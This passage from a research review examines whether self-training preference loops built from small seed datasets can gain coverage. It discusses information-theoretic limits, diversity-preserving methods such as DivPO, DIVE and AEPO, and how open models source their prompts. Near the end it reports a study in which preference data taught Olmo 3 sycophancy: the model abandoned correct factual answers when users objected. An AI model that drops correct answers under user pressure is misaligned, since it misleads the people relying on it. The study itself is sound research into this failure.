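With β at 0.1, training to the exact optimum would multiply the log-ratio by 10 even after a restart, but one pass over 160 pairs falls far short of that. A trait grew in only one restarted setting, which combined a larger dataset with a constant learning rate, and the growth stopped after the second round. Restarting may therefore give less protection when a developer trains for much longer in each round.

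Continuing from the previous model is not enough to cause amplification. Roe and colleagues found no significant growth when they continued supervised training on documents without restarting. Unlike supervised training, DPO also pushes the model away from the rejected answers, which probably explains the difference.

The text did not necessarily become more predictable as a trait grew. The researchers measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible choices for each next token. It rose along with the trait in the optimism runs, and it fell sharply only in three runs where the text became much less coherent. This contradicts the simple story that every round makes a model's output more uniform. However, a model can word its answers less predictably while turning every one into advice about luck. The branching factor would not detect this, or the drift in preference features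 that Kim and colleagues found. Their versions of SPA and iterative DPO both continued from the previous round's model. Restarting might have reduced the drift, but they did not test it.

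## Whether the loop can learn what the seed leaves out

Drift changes the balance among preferences that the seed already contains. Whether a loop can also gain tasks or values that the seed lacks is a separate matter, and there is a simple argument that it cannot:

1. Every seed set omits some tasks and some values.
2. Prompts grown from the seed stay close to it.
3. Labels become less reliable further from the seed.
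4. Nothing in the loop supplies what is missing.

If all four premises hold, more rounds add data but not coverage. The first almost certainly holds, because 175 tasks or 2,000 pairs cannot represent everything people ask for. But the model also draws on its pretraining. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that pretrained models already have a latent ability to reason well, and that very few examples can bring it out. A model may therefore do a task well even if the seed has no examples of it.

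Values are harder to recover in this way. Pretraining text comes from people with many different values, but it doesn't show which of those values a developer wants the model to follow. SPA's experiments with different seeds don't test whether the loop can recover values missing from the seed, because all the seed samples came from one dataset and covered much the same topics.

### How far generated prompts move from the seed

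*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested the second premise with the 175 seed tasks from Self-Instruct. They generated 1,000 prompts under each of several conditions and compared their embeddings with those of the seed tasks. Without a seed, the prompts varied quite a lot from model to model, and the two most varied sets, from DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.5, had Vendi scores of 12.0 and 11.1. Using the seed moved the prompts closer to the seed tasks, as the premise predicts, but in most cases it also made them more varied.

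The seed tasks had a Vendi score of 20.0. Showing a model a few of them as examples, as Self-Instruct does, produced prompts about as diverse as the seed. A method that draws on the whole seed set reached 29.1. Prompts can therefore stay near the seed and still be more varied. However, a set of 1,000 generated prompts may score higher than the 175 seed tasks partly because it is larger, and the score does not measure whether the new prompts include anything the seed lacks. The test also covered only one pass of generation and involved no training.

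Over several rounds, repetition can matter as much as distance from the seed. *R-Diverse* (2026) studies self-play, in which a model trains on problems it generates. With Qwen3-4B, the average mathematics score of an earlier method, R-Zero, fell after the third round, from 49.1 to 42.9 by the fifth. A version that penalized repeated problems, including rewordings that need the same skill, improved in every round and reached 52.6. The penalty supplies no new topics, so R-Zero probably failed to use the range its model already had.

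### Whether labels get worse far from the seed

The evidence on implicit rewards supports the third premise, but the premise fails for tasks whose answers a computer can check. For example, a unit test is as reliable on an unfamiliar program as on a familiar one.

A written scoring guide can make a judge more accurate on open-ended tasks. Yu and colleagues tested nine judges on 150 examples in which length, formatting or tone could mislead them. Without a guide, the judges picked the better answer 36 to 54 percent of the time, no better than guessing. With one, they picked it 64 to 84 percent of the time. The examples test for surface biases rather than distance from a seed, but the results suggest that some labelling errors are avoidable.

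*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) briefly describes an observation from ongoing work, in which a judge had to infer the criteria from each conversation and was then trained repeatedly on its own judgements. It accepted fewer answers every round and ended up rejecting nearly all of them, although the answers never changed. This suggests that a judge needs criteria from outside the loop to stay reliable, and those criteria are an addition to the seed.

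### What the data-processing inequality limits

Support for the fourth premise often comes from the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. The mutual information *I*(*X*; *Y*) measures how much knowing *Y* reduces uncertainty about *X*. Let *X* be what the developer wants the model to learn, and let *Z_t* be the model after round *t*. If each round uses only the current model and random sampling, then

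$$I(X; Z_{t+1}) \le I(X; Z_t)$$

The proof expands the information that both models together hold about *X* in two ways:

$$I(X; Z_t) + I(X; Z_{t+1} \mid Z_t) = I(X; Z_{t+1}) + I(X; Z_t \mid Z_{t+1})$$

The new model comes entirely from the old one, so it adds no information once the old one is known. The second term on the left is therefore zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative, which gives the inequality.

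It is tempting to conclude that a loop can never know more than its seed, but the starting model has also learned from pretraining. For a pretrained model *M*, a seed *D* and any outside input *W*, such as web text or a program that checks answers, the limit after any number of rounds is

$$I(X; Z_T) \le I(X; M) + I(X; D \mid M) + I(X; W \mid M, D)$$

The seed contributes only the middle term, the information it adds to the pretrained model. That term could be small even though the final model contains a great deal of information. SynPO's web keywords, for example, belong to the third term.

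When all three terms are zero, the fourth premise holds exactly. Suppose a hospital's staff prefer one of two report formats, and nothing in the pretraining text, the seed or the outside input indicates which. The model can only guess, and after a thousand rounds it will still have only a 50% chance of being right.

The inequality limits information, which is different from performance. Suppose a model gives the right answer to each question in 60 percent of samples and the same wrong answer in the other 40 percent. Picking the most common answer from enough samples will almost always give the right one, so the information is already in the model. Training the model to give its most common answer can raise its accuracy from 60 percent to nearly 100 percent without adding information.

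Li and colleagues go further and predict that performance will fall in a closed loop, because each round loses some information to sampling and training errors. That doesn't follow from the inequality, since a model can lose some information and make better use of the rest. Even *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), which is skeptical about self-improvement, treats the inequality as an upper bound that gives no guidance on which methods work within it.

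Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, raise the deeper objection that mutual information assumes a learner with unlimited computing power. Such a learner could work out a game's best strategy from its rules alone. AlphaZero became superhuman by learning from the rules of its games without human data, yet measured by mutual information it learned almost nothing. Finzi and colleagues propose a different measure, epiplexity, for the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data, and show that computation alone can increase it.

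A loop could therefore derive consequences of what its model has learned and train the model on them. This is promising for mathematics, where the answers follow from axioms. But the loop can't learn the hospital's report format this way, because the format doesn't follow from anything the model has learned. AlphaZero also had a perfect signal of who won each game, whereas a self-judging loop has only its own model's judgments.

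### Whether later rounds add new abilities

*Progress or Regress?* (2024) is an early test of whether repeated training adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Given up to 64 tries, its first-round model could already solve nearly all the problems that later models, whose answers were less varied, appeared to have learned to solve. Wu and colleagues found this for mathematics, programming and commonsense questions. The commonsense result means little, because those questions are multiple-choice and 64 random guesses would almost certainly include the right option, but chance cannot easily explain the programming result.

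The labels came from the dataset's true answers, so the loop had reliable outside information in every round, yet it added few abilities. This is largely because each of Wu and colleagues' pairs needed a correct sample, so a problem that the model never solved contributed nothing. When they trained on GSM8K and tested on algebra from a harder dataset, repeated DPO raised overall accuracy but widened the gap between the easiest and hardest problems.

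Later work has mostly used reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, and much of it agrees. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared trained models with their base versions across several model families. The trained models solved more problems with one try, but the base models solved more with enough tries. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the problems within 128 tries than its trained version. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 GSM8K problems that it rarely got right, and found sound reasoning for 24 of them. Distillation from a stronger model did add new reasoning patterns. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found the same result with the newer Qwen3-14B. Training raised accuracy by 2.1 points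 with one try, but the base model solved more problems with 64 tries.

There are clear exceptions. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the problems in one family of programming puzzles within 128 tries, but solved all of them after reinforcement learning in stages. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) describes the question as under active debate. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that the answer depends on the base model, the task and the length of training.

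The two sets of findings are consistent if learning depends on how often successes occur during training. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small models from scratch on text puzzles in which a familiar tool sometimes stops working and the player should switch to another. The reinforcement learning algorithm compares groups of attempts at the same puzzle, so the model can learn to switch only from groups in which at least one attempt switches and wins. The expected number of such groups, calculated before training, predicted which of 400 runs would learn to switch, with even odds at about 35 groups.

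When only one in 232 decisions in the models' pretraining data showed the switch, no run learned it on the original budget, and training made switching even rarer. With four to eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned it. Successful runs usually learned to switch in all nine kinds of puzzle. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one kind of puzzle during training, yet its probability of switching on that kind rose by 93 percentage points.

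This weakens the coverage argument, because a skill can spread to cases that the successful samples never included. But the model first has to use the skill successfully in some sample. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that when a problem has no correct attempts, the model needs outside structure, such as a curriculum, before it can learn from rewards. A bootstrapping loop that draws two to 16 answers per prompt for three rounds will also miss many abilities that more sampling would reach.

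In *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, the two kinds of training had opposite effects on diversity, but their success rates within 8 or 32 tries were too similar to tell them apart. Comparisons like these can therefore miss real changes in a model's range of answers. Reliable outside labels also don't guarantee lasting progress. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on programming problems with an automatic grader. Accuracy rose from 25 to 81 percent in 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. That was a single run, but accuracy also rose and then fell in shorter runs with several random seeds.

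### Training on a model's own text

Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, tested a loop with almost nothing added from outside. They had OLMo-2 models generate a billion tokens, continued pretraining the models on that text, and repeated this for three rounds. The models started each text from nothing or from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real document. The experiment used no preference pairs, so it bears only indirectly on preference loops.

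| Model | Average on six benchmarks at the start | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 7 billion parameters | 59.9 | 58.4 to 59.0 |
| OLMo-2, 13 billion parameters | 65.3 | 63.1 to 63.6 |

Filtering the text by how predictable it was to the model did not help either. Nakamura and colleagues found no consistent link between the text's diversity and the benchmark scores, but they measured diversity by mean pairwise distance, which can miss large changes. The text's quality seems a likelier cause. GPT-4o preferred real pretraining text to the 7-billion-parameter model's unprompted text in 86 percent of comparisons after one round and 98 percent after three.

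They conclude that the gains from successful self-improvement probably come from human-designed pipelines that bring in outside intelligence, not from the model refining itself. This agrees with the information-theoretic argument, but the experiments include no such pipeline, so they don't test this conclusion directly. In the control runs, training on real text improved the smaller model but not the larger one, so the larger model's failure to improve was not entirely due to the synthetic text.

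*Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result from a similar procedure. Qwen2.5-0.5B improved in reasoning, mathematics and code after training on text it had generated without a prompt, though some of the gain in mathematics later faded. Samples unrelated to grade-school mathematics problems helped with those problems as much as more similar samples did. The same procedure gave LLaMA-3.2-1B only small gains in comprehension and made its code worse.

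The learning rate may explain part of the disagreement, since the OLMo-2 experiments used a peak rate at least 60 times higher. Alemohammad and colleagues also used text from the original model only, so errors could not build up over rounds. Their explanation is that this kind of training brings out abilities the model already has from pretraining, and that Qwen had more of them. If so, two developers who start with different models could run the same loop on the same seed and recover quite different parts of what the seed leaves out.

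### What the convergence theory covers

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* seems to offer a more hopeful answer, since it proves that the effect of a poor starting model fades exponentially over rounds. "Poor" has a special meaning here. The paper measures the starting model π₀ by

$$\kappa_0 = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

where *y*\*(*x*) is the model's own most likely answer. If that answer has a probability of 1 percent for every prompt, κ₀ is 100. A poor model is therefore one whose probability is spread over many answers, whether or not any of them is right.

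After *T* rounds with *n* samples each, the chance that the most likely answer still has a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most about

$$\frac{A + B_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,n^{1/2}}, \qquad A = c^{-1/2}, \qquad B_T = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1 + (nc)^{1/2}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

Only *B_T* fades with more rounds. The theorem assumes that the model class contains the ideal solution, that prompts always come from the same distribution, and that β is small. It also assumes that the most likely answer always has probability at least *c* and leads the runner-up by a fixed margin γ.

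These assumptions make the result weaker than it sounds. The minimum *c* also applies to the starting model, so √κ₀ cannot exceed 1/√*c*, and extra rounds can at most halve the bound. With *c* at 0.01 and 10,000 samples per round, *A* + *B_T* is at most 20 after one round, 13 after two and 10.9 after three. *B_T* also shrinks very slowly for long answers. A 200-token answer has a total probability of less than one in a billion if each token has a probability of 90 percent, and with *c* that small, each round shrinks *B_T* by only about 0.1 percent.

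The theory doesn't account for whether the answers are right. The reward is the log-probability that the model gives its own answer, so under DPO's exact solution each round raises the probabilities to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales them. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 40 percent of the time and each of two better answers 30 percent of the time. With β at 1, the wrong answer's share rises to 47, 61 and 83 percent over three rounds. This counts as progress under the theorem. The loop ends up at the starting model's most likely answer, even if the model was not confident in it at first.

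The theorem gives no guarantee for topics outside the fixed prompt distribution. Even for topics within it, convergence adds no information about which answer people would prefer.

### More pairs from the same prompts

A small study of sonnets shows how the number of pairs can grow without any new prompts. Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to continue Shakespeare's sonnets from their first three lines. In each DPO pair, Shakespeare's continuation was the chosen answer and the model's was the rejected one. The scores measure overlap with the original text on a scale of 100:

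| Preference pairs | Where the prompts came from | Best gain over supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| 97 | Sonnets already used in supervised training | 0.19 |
| 65 | Sonnets held back from supervised training | 0.28 |
| 325 | The same 65 prompts, with up to five rejected answers each | 0 |

The largest set brought no gain, and its best score came before any preference training. Feng and Yang suggest that repeating a narrow set of prompts made training unstable. But the gains from the other sets were no larger than the 0.28-point standard deviation between repeated samplings from one model. The study used a single pass of DPO with a very small model, so it illustrates the difference between data and coverage but is weak evidence of how a modern loop would behave.

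Generating more data can add coverage when the source still holds unused material. In *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026), Qwen3-32B wrote 5,000 factual questions about a 600-cell table. The questions covered 504 cells, and the number was still rising at the end. Prompts that asked for summaries or possible uses of the table did worse, often producing claims that the table didn't support. The model could read the whole table for each question, whereas in a closed preference loop the only material beyond the seed is what the model retains from pretraining.

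## Keeping variety when seed data are scarce

A developer who cannot afford more labels can change four things: which pairs the model trains on, which answers it samples, which examples go into the seed, and what to add to the loop from outside. Of the remedies described earlier, PFP and experience replay change the training pairs, SeDi-Instruct renews the seed tasks, and choosing at random among several reward functions changes which answer is preferred. None of these remedies adds new topics by itself.

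### Choosing rare answers over common ones

Most loops pair the highest-scoring answer to a prompt with the lowest-scoring one, so other answers that are nearly as good gain nothing. Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), the method of Lanchantin and colleagues, keeps the DPO loss but picks the pairs differently:

1. Sample a pool of answers to the prompt and score each one with a reward model.
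2. Put the answers with scores near the top in a good set and those with scores near the bottom in a poor set.
3. Take the rarest answer in the good set as chosen.
4. Take the most common answer in the poor set as rejected.

A parameter ρ sets how wide the two sets are, as a share of the range between the highest score and the lowest:

$$s_{\text{good}} \ge s_{\max} - \rho\,(s_{\max} - s_{\min}), \qquad s_{\text{poor}} \le s_{\min} + \rho\,(s_{\max} - s_{\min})$$

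The meta-rewarding loop uses similar cut-offs to favor short answers. DivPO can measure an answer's rarity by how unlikely the model is to give it, by how rarely its words appear in the other answers, or by asking a language model.

Suppose a user wants a present for a friend who likes cooking, and the model's pool contains these five suggestions:

| Answer | Reward | How often the model gives it |
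|---|---|---|
| A cookbook | 9 | 30% |
| A good knife | 8 | 12% |
| A tin of saffron | 7 | 2% |
| A gift card | 3 | 10% |
| A bag of flour | 1 | 1% |

An ordinary loop would mark the cookbook as preferred and the flour as rejected, which trains the model to give its most common answer more often and a very rare one even less. With ρ at 25 percent, each set is 2 points wide, so the good set holds the first three answers and the poor set holds the last two. DivPO then marks the saffron as preferred and the gift card as rejected. With ρ at 10 percent, each set would hold only one answer, and DivPO would produce the same pair as the ordinary loop.

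Lanchantin and colleagues first tested DivPO on the prompt for random people that had produced so many Astrids. They counted the different first names, cities and occupations in 10,000 outputs and divided by the number of outputs in the required format. The average for the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 24.1 percent. After training it was as follows:

| Training | Pairs made once, in advance | New pairs made throughout training |
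|---|---|---|
| DPO | 20.4% | 8.5% |
| DivPO, rarity by word frequency | 45.0% | 54.1% |

The second column matters more for bootstrapping, because there the model keeps training on its own latest answers. This made ordinary DPO's output much less diverse and DivPO's more diverse. The paper reports a gain of 45.6 percent, but that figure is the difference in percentage points between 54.1 and 8.5, so DivPO's output was more than six times as diverse. The test was easy, though, because the model was trained and tested on one prompt and every output in the right format got the same reward. DivPO therefore never had to trade quality for rarity.

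A second test asked for five words that could appear in a story with a given title. With ρ at 30 percent, DivPO's answers were 74.6 percent more diverse than those of ordinary DPO, and their average reward was 6.4 percent lower. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 16 answers contained 58 different words with DivPO and 31 with DPO. The original Llama model then wrote full stories from these words, and most of the advantage disappeared. The stories for each title contained about 814 different words with DivPO, 15 percent more than the 708 with DPO. Stories from the original model's own keywords had 766, though these counts measure only wording.

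DivPO takes a lot of compute, mainly for sampling and scoring answers. The story test used 100 per title. The method protects diversity among responses to a single prompt but adds no new prompts. It can make an uncommon view more frequent if that view appears in the pool and scores well, but it can't recover an answer the model never gives. It also depends heavily on the scores. Lanchantin and colleagues used a separate reward model, whereas a judge trained on a few thousand seed pairs may be least reliable on the unusual answers DivPO is meant to select.

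### Larger pools and answers from earlier rounds

DIVE, a method from Qin and colleagues, enlarges the pool of candidate solutions as well as selecting from it. In each of six rounds, Mistral-7B writes 10 or 50 solutions to every training problem, and DIVE adds the solutions from all earlier rounds. With 10 new solutions per round, each problem has a pool of 60 by the last round. Reusing old solutions needs no extra sampling, and it can restore some of the variety that later models have lost, because earlier models produced more varied solutions.

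DIVE divides the pool into correct and incorrect solutions by comparing their final answers with the dataset's. It removes solutions whose embeddings lie far from the rest, because selecting for diversity alone had lowered accuracy. In each group, it then starts with a random solution and repeatedly adds whichever one makes the selection most diverse, until it has five.

These are the results on GSM8K from each method's best round. The diversity columns cover correct solutions only:

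| Method | Diversity in wording (distinct n-grams) | Diversity in meaning | Solved in one try | Solved within 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop, 10 solutions | 0.345 | 0.111 | 70.4% | 97.6% |
| Ordinary loop, 50 solutions | 0.309 | 0.106 | 71.8% | 97.5% |
| 50 solutions, earlier rounds added | 0.348 | 0.118 | 71.6% | 97.4% |
| 50 solutions, selected for diversity | 0.440 | 0.145 | 71.6% | 97.6% |
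| 50 solutions, both changes | 0.448 | 0.152 | 72.2% | 97.2% |

Sampling more solutions without selecting among them lowered diversity, probably because more problems then had both a correct and an incorrect solution, so the model trained on more pairs and changed more each round. Selection accounted for most of the improvement, and adding data from earlier rounds helped only a little. With both changes, diversity held steady or rose over the six rounds.

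As with DIVE's results on competition mathematics, the extra variety didn't clearly increase the number of problems solved, so its value depends on whether anyone wants different solutions for their own sake. DIVE also has a fixed set of real problems and reliable labels, which a self-judging loop lacks. On open-ended requests, a judge would have to sort the pool into good and bad responses, and the outlier filter might remove original answers along with bad ones. Like DivPO, DIVE protects response diversity but doesn't change prompt coverage. It skips any problem that the model always or never solves, so it can't teach a skill that is missing from every sample.

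### Spending a small labelling budget

Both methods start after someone has collected the seed. Jinnai and Honda (2024), in *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, ask which answers are worth labelling in the first place. Their method, AEPO, samples up to 128 answers to each prompt but sends only two to the annotator. For a pair of answers *a* and *b*, its selection score comes to

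$$\bar{u}(a) + \bar{u}(b) - \lambda\,u(a,b)$$

where *u*(*a*, *b*) is the similarity of their embeddings and *ū* is an answer's average similarity to the rest of the pool. The first two terms favor representative answers, which Jinnai and Honda treat as a sign of quality. The last term penalizes pairs that are too alike, and λ sets the balance.

Let A and B be near-paraphrases of a typical answer, C a different but fairly typical answer, and D a very odd one. Their average similarities are 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1. A has a similarity of 0.95 to B, 0.5 to C and 0.05 to D:

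| Pair | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.40 | 0.45 | −0.50 |
| A and C | 1.30 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| A and D | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

Without the penalty, AEPO would select two versions of the same answer for labeling. It picks A and C when λ is 1, and includes the unusual answer when λ is 2.

Jinnai and Honda compared AEPO with two other ways of spending the same budget. One labels two random answers to every prompt. The other labels more answers per prompt, pairs the best with the worst, and covers fewer prompts. The table gives Mistral-7B's win rate against its starting version on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, as scored by a reward model called Eurus:

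| What the annotator labels | Share of prompts covered | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two random answers | All | 57.1% |
| Four answers | Half | 58.2% |
| 128 answers | 1 in 64 | 52.9% |
| Two answers picked by AEPO, λ = 0 | All | 55.3% |
| Two answers picked by AEPO, λ = 1 | All | 60.3% |

Choosing representative answers without regard for diversity did worse than choosing at random. Using the whole labelling budget on a few prompts did worst, though the resulting model also had far fewer pairs to learn from. Labelling all 128 answers to every prompt, which took 64 times the budget, reached 67.3 percent.

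AEPO's advantage is modest. Under a second reward model, PairRM, it scored 57.0 percent and the version with four answers scored 56.6. AEPO did best on Anthropic's harmlessness data, but on the helpfulness data, labelling eight answers to a quarter of the prompts scored slightly higher under both reward models. A reward model replaced human annotators throughout, so the experiments don't test whether AEPO captures disagreement between people.

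Generating the pool takes computing time but does not raise the labelling cost. AEPO makes the answers in the seed pairs more varied, but the paper does not measure whether the trained model's answers also become more varied. The developer still has to choose the prompts. AEPO could also leave out minority views, because an answer that few others resemble scores low unless λ is large.

### Candidates that let people disagree

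Careful selection doesn't help if every reply in the pool expresses the same values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all the candidate replies are secular, the labels can't record that some people wanted a religious one.

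To find out how often this happens, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of 20 everyday prompts, people picked one of four answers, three of which the researchers had prepared to express different values. The values lay on two scales from the World Values Survey, one from traditional to secular and the other from "survival" values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression. Within each country, people varied widely on both scales.

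The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, and a GPT-4o judge scored the answers on the same scales. In English, nearly all the models scored as secular and in favor of self-expression. Only 41 percent of people scored at least as high as the lowest model on both scales, so the other 59 percent preferred values that no model expressed by default. Sets of four answers sampled independently from one model included a traditional answer 15 percent of the time and a survival-oriented one 30 percent of the time. Raising the sampling temperature did not reliably help.

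A simple change to the prompt increased variety. Zhang and colleagues asked one model to write all four answers at once and have them "represent diverse values". Traditional answers then appeared in 60 percent of sets and survival-oriented ones in 53 percent. They call this method negatively correlated sampling, because the presence of one kind of answer makes a second answer of that kind less likely. The models could evidently express the other values but rarely did so unprompted.

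The way candidates are generated made a large difference in a training experiment on preference data. The researchers used prompts from PRISM, and the GPT-4o judge labelled each pair according to one of the four values. They then trained Llama models on these labels with supervised training, DPO or reinforcement learning. With ordinary samples as candidates, the trained models expressed the value better than their starting versions only about half the time, even when the candidates came from 21 different models. With negatively correlated candidates from one model, they did so about 70 to 90 percent of the time. The same judge labelled the data and scored the results, which probably inflates the win rates but not the contrast between the two kinds of candidates.

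Zhang and colleagues used this sampling to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are not in English. At least ten people labelled each of 2,582 prompts, which makes it possible to see where annotators disagree. Annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour, so few developers could afford to collect a similar dataset. But the sampling method itself costs almost nothing and would work equally well for a seed of 2,000 pairs.

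This is the only remedy so far aimed at the range of people whose preferences the data represent. It can also bring in values that the model's usual answers leave out, if the annotators hold them. If a model labels the pairs, its own values determine which answer is preferred, however varied the candidates are. Human labels aren't enough either if the developer pools them, because DPO will then push the model toward what the majority prefers. Serving the minority would require separate models or some form of personalization. The experiments used only one round of training, so it is unknown how long the added values would last over repeated rounds.

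### Answers from several models

Developers can also take answers from other models. Schaffelder and Gatt fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on about 15,000 prompts with answers from a single Llama model, from four models of similar size, or from people. This was supervised training, not preference training, and the prompts were always the same. They measured how predictable each trained model's answers were to the original model, using perplexity, which is 1 for fully predictable text and rises as the text becomes more surprising:

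| Source of the training answers | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| One Llama model of the same size | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| Four models of similar size | 1.38 | 1.26 |
| People | 2.68 | 2.41 |

The models became slightly more predictable after training on answers from a single source and slightly less predictable after training on answers from four. Training on human answers had a far larger effect than either. Models trained on several sources also became better at predicting human text.

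The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of sources, because the single source was always a Llama model, while three of the four in the mixture were not. Part of the effect may come from unfamiliar answers of any kind. When the 70-billion-parameter model trained on answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama alone, its perplexity rose to 1.27, the same as when it trained on answers from four models of its own size. But for every size of source model tested, four sources gave a higher perplexity than one.

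Schaffelder and Gatt also found that fine-tuning made models less biased toward their own text when judging. Human data reduced the bias most, and data from a single model reduced it least. Lower bias could help a loop in which the model labels its own answers, although they did not test one.

Using several models to write answers keeps the wording varied. It adds no new topics unless the other models also write prompts, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that it adds little variety in values, since their 21 models mostly shared the same values. It requires access to those models, and it is distillation, so the data no longer come only from the seed.

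Answers from other models can also carry unwanted habits. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examined Olmo 3's preference data, about half of which pairs a chosen answer from a strong model, Qwen3-32B, with a rejected answer from a weak one, Qwen3-0.6B. The researchers asked models factual questions that the models could answer correctly, then had the user object. After DPO, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 switched to a wrong answer 32 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before.

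When one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one, as in the DPO experiments with planted traits, the trained model learns whatever distinguishes the two. Qwen3-32B gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Training only on these pairs produced a model that gave in 35 percent of the time, even though the data contain no examples of a model doing so. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers lowered the rate to 0.6 percent. Removing up to 60,000 suspect examples made little difference, because the effect came from small differences across the whole dataset.

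Most of the remaining pairs came from a pool of 23 models, with GPT-4.1 choosing the winners. Training on those pairs alone produced less than half of the increase. Mixing sources seems to dilute the habits of any one model, which is a second reason to use several. A closed loop can't mix sources this way because both answers come from the same model.

### Where current projects get their prompts

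Recent open models mostly avoid the problem of a small seed set by starting with a large one. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists the sources of nearly 260,000 prompts used for DPO in its Instruct version. About 12 percent come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and 9 percent from UltraFeedback. Models wrote another 13 percent from personas. Most of the rest come from existing datasets for mathematics, code, science, safety and following precise instructions. The large majority had already been used in supervised training.

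Other projects also reuse existing data. *EngGPT2* (2026) takes all its preference prompts from its supervised training data, to keep the two stages consistent. It uses the same two Qwen models as Olmo 3 to write the answers, so it may have picked up the same tendency to give in. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 100,000 preference pairs. The writing prompts come from the supervised data, and an in-house reward model scores the answers. People built and labelled the pairs for following instructions. For *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026), a Hebrew and English model, the developers translated existing preference examples into Hebrew and added pairs that target particular behaviors, for 260,000 examples in all. The translated examples keep the topics and preferences of the original data.

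These are open models, and the leading companies don't publish their preference data. Still, all four projects had far more material than a seed of a few thousand examples, and their developers focused on selecting prompts rather than generating more.

Adding more prompts does not always help. In the Olmo 3 experiments, scores on AlpacaEval and a set of logic puzzles stopped improving at about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on competition mathematics kept rising for longer. Adding more programming prompts lowered the programming scores. The developers therefore tried nine mixtures and kept the one that worked best.

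They also found that the answers in a pair need to differ clearly in quality. When they replaced the models that wrote the answers with better ones, the average benchmark score stayed at about 55.5, apparently because all the answers were now good. The score rose to 57.4 when they made sure that weak models contributed and always used the worst answer as the rejected one. A bootstrapped loop could have the same problem, because its pairs would offer less contrast to learn from as its answers converge.

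Public prompts also have gaps. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) compared five open preference datasets, one of them devoted to code. In the other four, requests for information made up 37 to 51 percent of the prompts, while editing, role play, brainstorming and planning made up only 2 to 6 percent each. The datasets also overlap, so combining them yields fewer distinct prompts than their combined size.

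Djuhera and colleagues then built a mixture from all five datasets. Their first version kept only well-written prompts whose chosen answer scored higher than the rejected one, which removed many of the requests for information and reasoning. Adding mathematics and code, and then restoring some of the lost kinds of prompts, raised Llama-3.1-8B's average over 14 benchmarks from 54.2 to 56.0. Training on the largest of the original datasets gave 54.0 with over 40 percent more data. Filtering for quality can therefore unintentionally reduce prompt coverage, which developers can detect by counting the prompts of each type before and after filtering.

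Taking prompts from public collections costs little because they need no labels, although someone has to check licenses and remove duplicates and test questions. It protects prompt coverage and, unlike choosing better pairs or sampling more answers, can add topics that the seed lacks, but it doesn't add preferences about those topics. A developer who can afford a few hundred more labels could use them on the new topics, where a judge trained on the original seed has the least training data.
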